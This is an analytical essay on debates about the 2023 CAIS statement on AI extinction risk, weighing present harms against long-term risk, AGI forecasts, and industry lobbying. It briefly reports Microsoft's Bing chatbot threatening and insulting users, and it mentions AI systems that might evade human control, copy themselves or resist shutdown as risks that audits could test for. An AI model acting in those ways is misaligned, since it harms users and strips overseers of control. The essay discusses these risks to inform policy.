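The first root cause they named is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example, the health algorithm, is a good one. Bengio worries about a machine that follows the letter of an instruction but misses its purpose, and the algorithm did this on a small scale by identifying expensive patients when the hospital wanted to find sick ones. But the hospital could correct its algorithm once somebody had found the error, while the signers fear systems that nobody will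 be able to correct. The example shows that people give machines the wrong goals, but it doesn't show whether a machine could then escape correction.

Many of the critics' cases do not fit this first root. "Even if these systems work as intended, they can still be harmful," Gebru told a conference in Calgary in the same week as the statement, according to Lowey (2023), in *Use AI?*. A face-recognition system that never made mistakes would have spared Porcha Woodruff her arrest, but it would also have helped police identify everyone at a protest and helped Iran's morality police find every driver without a headscarf. Solving the signers' technical problem could make these harms worse, because the systems would more reliably do what their owners want.

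The second root cause Brauner and Chan identified is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability. They cited Microsoft's rush to release its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten and insult users. This explanation covers more of the critics' cases, including low pay for moderators and the use of artists' work without permission. It fits public bodies less well, since the Dutch tax authority had no competitors. Brauner and Chan attributed that scandal to the pursuit of efficiency. Weak accountability fits nearly every case. Gebru and colleagues complained about it too, and it is the point on which the two sides agree most closely.

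### Shared and separate remedies

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had already tried to turn this agreement into policy. In the week after the statement, its *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed three proposals. The first came from the AI Now Institute, which wanted to stop developers of general-purpose AI from using "a standard legal disclaimer" to avoid responsibility for harm. Without such a rule, a large company could train a model, sell access to it, and leave the smaller firms that build products with it to pay for any harm. CAIS thought liability would help the victims of misinformation and bias and make developers take safety more seriously.

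Liability works best for present harms, because a victim can sue. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could cost far more than any company or insurer could pay. To get around this, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests that when a system causes a small harm that reveals a similar but much larger danger, a court could also make its developer pay for having created the larger risk. That might work for a model that helps someone carry out a minor cyberattack, but it would do little for a person who loses benefits because of a biased score, since that injury does not reveal a similar risk of human extinction.

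Depending on its details, a liability law could also leave out the critics' cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* proposes strict liability only for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. AI built for one field would stay under that field's legal standards. The hospital's algorithm and Detroit's face-recognition software were each built for one field, so the new rule would not have changed much for their victims.

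CAIS's second proposal, also from AI Now, was to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its development, including the choice of training data. The two sides want this for partly different reasons, so they could support the same bill while disagreeing about extinction risk. Critics want to reduce bias and get artists paid. CAIS mentioned both aims, but also hoped that more oversight of data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". Whittaker's preferred remedy, privacy law, could have a similar effect by limiting the data that companies have for building more powerful models.

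The third proposal was human oversight, which lets a person override an automated decision. The Center for AI Safety took the wording from the European Union's draft AI Act, although its newsletter attributed it to AI Now. Brauner and Chan also wanted human oversight of critical decisions. But the Detroit case is a reason to expect less from oversight than its supporters do. Police officers had the chance to reject the false match, and they arrested Woodruff anyway. Oversight helps only if the people doing it have the time, the evidence and the willingness to overrule the system.

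Independent audits are probably the best of the shared remedies. Brauner and Chan noted that audits had already exposed bias in face recognition, and thought they could also catch systems that evade human control or copy themselves. One law could give auditors access for both purposes, but each would need its own tests. Comparing error rates between Black and white patients doesn't show whether a model would resist being shut down, so a regulator with one budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of test.

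Other remedies address only present harms or only longer-term risks. Brauner and Chan proposed that governments monitor large uses of computing power, which could reveal who is training the most capable models. Such monitoring would miss a hospital's cost-prediction software, which needs very little computing power. Higher wages and counseling for Kenyan moderators, a ban on police face recognition, or a union contract on digital replicas of actors would help people now but would not make a future superintelligence easier to control. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) argued that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks and did not cover broader, longer-term ones.

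A few remedies may conflict. Bengio wanted regulators to control access to dangerous systems to keep them from bad actors. Gebru and colleagues objected to the concentration of power, and strict limits on access could leave the most capable systems with a small number of approved companies. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) points out, however, that a decentralized industry may be harder to police. Brauner and Chan conceded that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk. The two kinds of work may call for opposite policies on who should hold the most powerful systems.

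## The view that extinction risk may be real but is not the priority

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to the CAIS statement on the day it came out. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, Howard is from the AI research group fast.ai, and Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. They objected only to calling the prevention of runaway AI a global priority. Unlike Gebru and Bender, they did not call runaway AI a fantasy. Their argument is hard for signers to dismiss because it starts from much of what signers believe.

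### The argument and its dilemma

Lazar and colleagues did not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A global priority must be urgent as well as important.
- Whatever harm a rogue AI system could do, people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously are far more likely to do, and much earlier.
- Most signers believe that runaway AI is some way off and requires a major scientific advance that nobody can foresee.
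- AI is already causing serious harm, which governments can reduce now.
- Governments should therefore give more weight to the nearer risks.

They asked whether extinction from AI was "equally pressing" when compared with pandemics and nuclear war, the statement's own examples. In May 2023 the world was still in a pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Catastrophic climate change, which the statement leaves out, had very likely begun.

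This question led to a dilemma. If signers think that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and call for their elimination. If signers don't think this, extinction from AI is less pressing than a pandemic or a nuclear war and should not be given the same priority.

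Lazar and colleagues gave another reason to start with present harms. They argued that if a society won't do the hard work of managing the AI it has, nobody should trust it to manage future AI.

### Would misuse come first?

A model that could design a dangerous virus would be dangerous as soon as a terrorist had access to it. To be dangerous by itself, the model would also need aims of its own and a way to evade the control of the people who run it. So misuse would plausibly come first.

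But this premise fits badly with the conclusion. If a "rogue human" with AI could cause any harm that a rogue system could, and much earlier, then extinction from AI could come sooner than people who worry only about rogue systems suppose. Lazar and colleagues avoid this result by taking "from AI" to mean from an autonomous system. David Krueger did not limit the statement that way, and on his reading their premise is a reason to sign it.

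They could answer that very few people want to kill everyone, and that misuse would mostly cause smaller disasters. That seems right, but they would then have to give up the claim that misuse includes every harm a rogue system might cause.

Forecasters expect smaller disasters first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happened at all, the experts put even odds on it happening by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, so carelessness may matter at least as much as intent to harm.

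### Distant dangers and early work

"Urgent" can mean that the harm will come soon or that the work has to start soon. Both are often true of the same problem, but work that takes a long time may have to start soon even when the harm is far off.

Suppose governments would need 15 years to learn how to test a dangerous kind of AI, agree on a treaty and train inspectors. Suppose also that the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from five to 25 years from now. If governments start today, they will be ready in year 15, and there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives before then. If they wait five years, they will be ready in year 20, and the chance rises to 75%. Each year of delay adds five percentage points to the chance that they will be too late, even though the expected date of arrival is 15 years away.

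Delay also adds to present harms, since more families lose benefits or homes in each of those five years. The example shows only that the earlier danger isn't necessarily the more urgent one, not that extinction risk should take priority.

Climate change, which is on the critics' own list, also shows that a distant harm can be urgent. Much of the worst damage is decades away, but action is urgent because power stations and cars last for decades and the carbon they emit lasts longer. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very fast progress in AI, gives two more examples in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to later work by Narayanan. It says that antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in big cities would be much easier to deal with now if people had acted decades ago. It concedes that more distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, which makes early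 work on them less valuable.

That concession matters more if Lazar and colleagues were right that no one can anticipate the crucial advance, because people could then spend fifteen years preparing for the wrong kind of machine. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor compared the problem to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

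A treaty or a trained inspectorate depends less on the details of an AI system than a technical safeguard does. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones, and said this "definitely means applying the precautionary principle". They therefore accepted some early work on new risks, and they disagree with the signers about how much of it there should be.

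### A small chance of disaster soon

The dilemma leaves out anyone who thinks that AI probably won't kill everyone in the next ten years but might. Such a person has no reason to expect disaster from the next model, but doesn't think the danger is far off. According to *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is a "credible near-term risk" that calls for investigation and precautions. One commenter replied that there was little evidence that human-level AI was near, because language models lacked abilities it would need, such as a combination of learning and planning. This is an objection to the 1% estimate, and doesn't show that the dilemma covers every view.

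The middle case is a better defense of the statement than of the executives who signed it. No regulator would license a power station with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the country, let alone the world. An executive who believes AI carries odds like those needs a good reason to keep building it. The usual reason is that rivals would carry on and might be less careful, so one company's shutdown would achieve little. Handing the data centers to national governments would not solve this problem, since the governments are rivals too. In 2026 several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, though none of them shut down their company.

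Some of the researchers had already done much of what the dilemma required. Two months before the statement, Max Tegmark's institute had called for a halt to training the most powerful systems.

Even if signers behaved inconsistently, their warning could still be true, just as a heavy smoker can be right that smoking causes cancer. The dilemma is a better test of whether particular signers believed what they signed than of whether extinction is a priority.

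### The forecasts of 2026

Lazar and colleagues cited no survey for their claim that most signers thought runaway AI was "a way off yet", and not all the signers who gave dates agreed. Hinton's estimated range began at five years, and Bengio thought human-level machines might be only a few years away. If Bengio was right that larger versions of existing systems could reach that level, an unforeseeable scientific advance might not be necessary.

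Progress since then gives him some support. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 prediction that four familiar sources of improvement would keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, further training by trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far.

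Two founders of DeepMind now expect AGI very soon. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who signed the statement, said it was two to three years away, down from the three to five he gave earlier that year (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing one by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Shane Legg's forecast is for "Minimal AGI", which, as the name suggests, is probably a lower standard. On 25 November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

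Both men work for a company that would profit from AGI, which is a reason for caution. Forecasters with less at stake expect it much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

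Even these slower forecasts don't put AGI safely in the distance. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI within 13 years, by 2039, which is a middle case that the dilemma leaves out. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to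 18 months would have done well. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years in the same proportion gives two to nine years, or between 2028 and 2035. However, Todd's correction is based on short-range forecasts and may not hold for longer ones.

Experts have underestimated AI progress most clearly in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class problem in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

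AGI is not the same as runaway AI, and a date for one isn't a date for the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave separate odds that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. The median experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
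| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would leave most people alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower. Even so, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Either share is large enough to place AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, the comparison that Lazar and colleagues rejected.

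Their premise about timing was a reasonable guess in May 2023 but is hard to defend now. The premise that governments can reduce present harms today still holds, because it doesn't depend on timing. Short timelines do weaken the suggestion that society should learn to govern AI by dealing with present harms first, since regulators who might have only two to nine years would have to address present harms and extinction risk at the same time.

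### On whose terms?

In July 2023 Lazar continued the argument in the journal *Science* with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office and one of the women whose warnings Tawana Petty said the industry had ignored. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson 2023) moved from how to rank the risks to the research program meant to reduce them. Large companies were reportedly funding AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from their current products. Britain had just given £100 million to a new taskforce on the most general AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda likely to receive such money was inadequate.

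They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The hospital algorithm that used cost in place of need illustrates this, because the harm came from the health system around it and not from errors in its predictions. *AI safety on whose terms?* extends this argument to future harms, claiming that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. The word "only" makes this a strong claim. A regulator could use such an approach to learn who controls a system and who profits from it, but finding out whether a model will obey an order to shut down is mostly a technical problem.

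A workshop Lazar helped organize at Stanford discussed who should have a say. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society reported that much work on AI safety left out community advocacy groups, although it was unclear exactly what role they should play.

Some people thought that widening the term "AI safety" would make it useless. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who objected to the "purposeful confusion of terms" between saving civilization and correcting the mix of people in AI-generated pictures. A wrongful arrest would have been a fairer example than the trivial one Solana chose, but his worry is sensible, because a government that funds "safety" should know what it is funding.

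*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the broad meaning of "AI safety". It argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without "arbitrary distinctions" between established safety topics and others such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Funding would then no longer depend on whether work is labelled "safety", but this wouldn't settle the dispute between Lazar and the signers, who would still have to agree on what the merits are.

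### AI as normal technology

Narayanan has responded to faster progress by separating what AI can do from what it does to society. In April 2025 he and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but through people and organizations. Inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to change how they work all take time, and they expected the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They thought people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and called superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

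This position is more skeptical than the one Narayanan took with Lazar and Howard, and it has a better argument for ranking catastrophe lower. Narayanan and Kapoor called AI that escapes human control a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero but that people might find out through research. Their example was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrasted this kind of risk with nuclear war, where more observation would probably not remove the uncertainty.

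The AI Futures Project replied that forecasters are hardly more certain about nuclear war. Two groups of skilled forecasters had disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project also recalled that in early March 2020 some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about, because the forecast depended on unproven assumptions.

The asteroid is an odd example for arguing that speculative risks deserve low priority. Astronomers who find a 2% chance of an impact measure the orbit again as soon as they can, and if the odds stayed at 2%, governments would have to consider deflecting the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted research to reduce the uncertainty about AI, so they may be closer to the signers than their wording suggests.

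They also tied their view to testable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, and that it would do no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, "soon to be" is the safer description, because the prediction fails only if AI clearly beats the best human teams.

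### Resilience and the missing quadrant

Slow adoption of AI offers little protection against misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson made this argument in May 2026. He accepted that AI was having normal effects on jobs but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. This returned them to the 2023 argument about rogue humans.

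They proposed building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against engineered diseases, and using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before cyberattackers do. They preferred this to keeping powerful models from people who might misuse them, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best.

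These measures would help against human attackers whether or not AI ever escapes control. They might do much less against a system far more capable than its opponents, which is the case the signers fear. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that governments' record on resilience was "underwhelming", because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, so it seems to need early work.

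By November the emphasis had changed again. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization, STABL, and described its outlook with a two-by-two chart. One axis is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the obstacles that slow that transformation, such as regulation, habit and the length of clinical trials. Many AI executives take only the transformation seriously, while some defenders of existing professions and institutions take only the obstacles seriously. STABL wants to take both seriously and thinks few others do.

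In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no need to look beyond their scenario of gradual change. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they treat the signers' scenario as something to measure. They plan to look for early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates research on AI. They are still doubtful, because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

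None of STABL's four founding theses ranks present harms above future ones. One is that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks in general. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who defend the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. That separates them from critics who would rather keep some systems out of use altogether.

Seth Lazar has moved closer to the signers in a different way. His website lists AI safety among his research subjects at the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which he founded. In undated slides, the lab warns against dismissing the idea that AGI "might kill us all" because it sounds like science fiction, though the lab itself asks what happens if AGI doesn't. On governance, the slides describe preventing extinction as a matter of implementation and political will: "Totally feasible;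 likely to be stuffed up." A danger that governments could avert but probably won't is a good candidate for a global priority, and a public warning from scientists is one of the few ways to create political will.

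## Did the statement serve the companies whose leaders signed it?

A public warning creates political will only if people trust the reasons behind it. Five of the first ten signatories on the CAIS list worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including all three chief executives. Critics asked what those companies stood to gain, and their answers often failed to separate four charges: that the executives did not mean what they signed, that the warning advertised their products, that it invited rules that favor established companies, and that it expressed an ideology the executives sincerely held.

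### Bluffing, advertising and capture

Dylan Baker's phrase, "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", combines two of the charges. "Disguised" implies that the signers were insincere, and "hype" implies that they were advertising. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff also called the warning "a form of bluffing" and compared the signers to people who shout "hold me back!" But he told Popular Science that most of the signers meant well.

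At RightsCon, Timnit Gebru called talk of existential risk "a diversion tactic" used by "the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Ryan-Mosley reported that Gebru also mocked Geoffrey Hinton for comparing GPT-4 to a butterfly a few months before he called AI an existential risk. Hinton's two remarks are compatible, since someone can admire a machine's abilities and fear them for the same reason. He had also quit his job at Google, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote the company.

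The statement's wording makes insincerity hard to prove. Sullivan's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make an enormous effort to prevent it. Yudkowsky could sign because the sentence also sounds true to someone who thinks the problem is "sorta under control but not certainly so". An executive who privately believed that would not be lying by signing, even while telling investors that the company had the problem under control.

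The statement could serve as marketing even if its signers believed it. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the signers had cast themselves as the heroes who would save everyone from a danger they had built. Matteo Wong raised similar suspicions about public relations in *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (The Atlantic, 2023).

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the fullest case in Undark that the statement served the companies. Calo knew many of the signers and thought most of them were genuinely worried. But he wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a business that hears AI could end the world will also conclude that it needs AI. Governments may conclude the same when they think about China. Calo also thought the warning would cost the companies little. Fixing biased or inaccurate products takes staff and money, whereas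 he expected "mitigating the risk of extinction" to produce little more than white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories.

The third charge is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to protect themselves. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* describes AI regulation as a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem. The phrase comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists sincerely supported those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed.

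Altman had asked for licenses two weeks before the statement, and licenses can favor large companies. Suppose a license requires tests and paperwork that cost $20 million a year. A company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to spend all of it.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute suspected a different kind of capture. She pointed to the "very, very delicate phrasing" of OpenAI's calls for regulation, which were always for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold. Such rules would leave out everything the company was already selling. The New Republic has since made a related charge against Altman and Amodei, arguing that if only they understand what their products can do, nobody else seems qualified to regulate them.

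### The beliefs that Torres and Gebru call TESCREAL

The fourth charge takes the executives at their word and objects to what they believe. The philosopher Émile Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- Extropianism is an early and very optimistic version of transhumanism.
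- Singularitarianism expects machine intelligence to transform the world abruptly.
- Cosmism looks forward to intelligent life spreading through space.
- Rationalism here means a mostly online community that tries to reason better and has long worried about AI.
- Effective altruism tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

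Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, applied the idea of the TESCREAL bundle to the CAIS statement. According to Torres, the bundle's followers envision trillions of happy beings spread across the galaxies, nearly all of them living in computer simulations. They think they probably need AGI to get there but that a badly built AGI could kill everyone, so they warn about the technology while building it.

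Torres also argued that these people mean something unusual by "extinction", and distinguished three kinds. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors that lack something important, such as consciousness. If happy digital minds gradually replaced people, the extinction would only be terminal, and Torres thinks many TESCREALists would welcome it. If an AGI killed everyone to make paperclips, the extinction would not be final, because the AGI would survive, but it would be normative, and TESCREALists would consider it a catastrophe.

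The person Torres describes and an ordinary reader would both want to stop the paperclip machine, but they would disagree about what should happen if the machine were benevolent and humanity slowly disappeared. That disagreement is serious, but it isn't a reason to oppose the CAIS sentence, which is about preventing extinction and not about what future to aim for.

The quotations are also weaker evidence about the signers than they appear. Torres quoted William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Altman, who all signed, but some of the most startling passages come from Larry Page of Google, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Derek Shiller, none of whom is on the list of signers at launch. Torres acknowledged that not every signer was a TESCREAList, but said that many notable signers were and that at least 90% of CAIS's funding came from that community.

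According to Time, Gebru and Torres also argue that these ideologies are linked to eugenics and lead their followers to tolerate inequality and poverty if that slightly raises the chance of creating AI safely. Jacobin (2025) used their work to explain why technology executives equivocate about whether humanity should continue. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers only a loosely connected group of beliefs. An effective altruist who buys mosquito nets and a transhumanist who wants to upload his mind may have little in common.

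The ideology charge conflicts with the insincerity charge. Altman can't have faked a fear of extinction and also held it as an article of faith. Critics could apply the two charges to different signers, but they seldom say which signers they mean. Each charge also leads to different expectations about what the companies would do:

| Charge | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | Executives expressed the fear only when it was useful to them |
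| Marketing | Companies with AI to sell repeated the warning, and it helped sales |
| Capture | Companies supported binding rules that hurt rivals or spared their own products |
| Ideology | Executives expressed the fear early and in private, and kept building |

### Who signed, by employer

The Center for AI Safety's list had 376 names on 31 May 2023. The large AI companies account for 65 of them, or about 17%:

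| Employer | Signers |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 33 |
| Other parts of Google | 5 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Anthropic | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 |
| Meta | 0 |

Four of these people also worked at universities. The table leaves out Adam D'Angelo, who sat on OpenAI's board, and the heads of smaller AI companies such as Inflection and Stability AI. Adding them would make little difference, because most signatories are professors, including many in fields that don't sell AI products, such as physics and philosophy.

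That is a good reply to anyone who calls the whole statement an industry campaign, but it reveals very little about the executives, because an astronomy professor's good faith in signing is not evidence of Altman's. The order of the names also matters, because newspapers reported the people at the top, where company leaders were heavily overrepresented.

A count by employer also doesn't show who owned shares in an AI company, had a research grant from one or had previously worked for one, as Hinton had. It can't test Torres's claim either, because where people work doesn't establish what they believe. The list does include three people from Open Philanthropy and two from Longview Philanthropy, foundations with roots in effective altruism that fund work on catastrophic risks. That fits what Torres wrote about CAIS's funding, but five names out of 376 hardly show that the movement controlled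 the list.

The absences are more informative. Meta's leaders did not sign, though a later version of the Center for AI Safety's list includes two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. Nobody on the launch list gave Amazon, Apple or Nvidia as an employer.

Regulatory capture explains Meta's absence from the signatories better than advertising does, because good advertising would have given Meta a reason to sign. Meta had begun sharing its models with outside researchers, and a licensing system would probably have been harder on models that anyone could copy than on models that a company kept on its own servers. But Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also sincerely thought the warning was wrong, which is enough to explain the absence.

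### What the executives said before and after

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the best case against charges that the statement was insincere or a form of marketing. In late 2024, he investigated whether fear of an AI apocalypse was a Big Tech conspiracy. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and most had profited enormously from AI. Lovely reasoned that if the warning served these companies' interests, their leaders would have been repeating it. Only one of them, Elon Musk, explicitly said that AI might end humanity.

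The others mostly dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like his would harm the world.

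Zuckerberg evidently expected talk of catastrophe to bring unwelcome regulation. That is hard to reconcile with a conspiracy of large companies, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Frightening people might help a young laboratory that has to raise billions of dollars and recruit scarce researchers, whereas a company as rich as Microsoft can get attention without it.

Lovely therefore looked at what the founders of those laboratories had said earlier. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was not founded until about ten months later, so he can't have invented that fear to sell ChatGPT. An employee at one of the leading companies also told Lovely, after many private conversations, that the founders' concern was usually genuine and had little to do with hype or regulatory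 capture.

Altman's tone later changed. In November 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention the possibility. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the company grew. On that account, Altman was sincere when he first warned of extinction and later expressed optimism to help sell the company.

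A less charitable reading is that OpenAI began as a safety project, so warnings helped it attract money and talent, and Altman dropped them when they became a nuisance. The public record fits both readings. The simple charge of insincerity fits Amodei poorly. He also began to emphasize AI's benefits in 2024, but Lovely considered him the most worried of the leaders apart from Musk.

There is very little evidence on whether the warning sold anything. ChatGPT was already extremely popular in May 2023, and nobody seems to have measured whether the statement brought in customers or investors. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future, so most of the public did not need persuading. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders now seem baffled when people take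 their warnings at face value and turn against them. The warning could still have impressed corporate buyers while alarming voters. Calo's account of how it might work as marketing is plausible, but the sales it predicts are still speculative.

The ideology charge fits the record of private and early statements better. It would also explain why executives kept building what they feared, but they may simply have expected rivals to build it anyway. Both motives may have been at work, and an executive could have either one and still care whether people survive.

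### Lobbying on the EU AI Act and SB 1047

Regulatory capture is the easiest charge to test, because companies have to put their views on particular laws in writing. Three weeks after the statement, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents to show that OpenAI had worked to weaken the EU's AI Act while its leaders publicly called for stronger guardrails.

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In a 2022 paper to EU officials, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk. The draft that European lawmakers approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that they should. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for", the International Business Times reported. Other companies wanted the same change, so OpenAI's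 paper may not have been the cause.

In the week before the statement, Altman had also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules were too burdensome, though he partly withdrew the threat, according to DW. All this fits Myers West's suspicion, because OpenAI wanted rules for machines that did not exist yet and fewer rules for the products that brought in money. But the 2022 paper predates the statement, so it can't show that the statement was a means of getting what OpenAI wanted.

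A better test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered only models costing more than about $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and protect employees who reported dangers. Start-ups could not afford to train such models, so nearly all the burden would have fallen on the largest companies. It was the kind of law Myers West said OpenAI always asked for, with a threshold high enough to exempt most products already on sale.

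OpenAI opposed Wiener's California AI safety bill and, in a letter to him, restated its support for federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve America's lead over China and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so in practice OpenAI's position would have left companies without such rules at the time.

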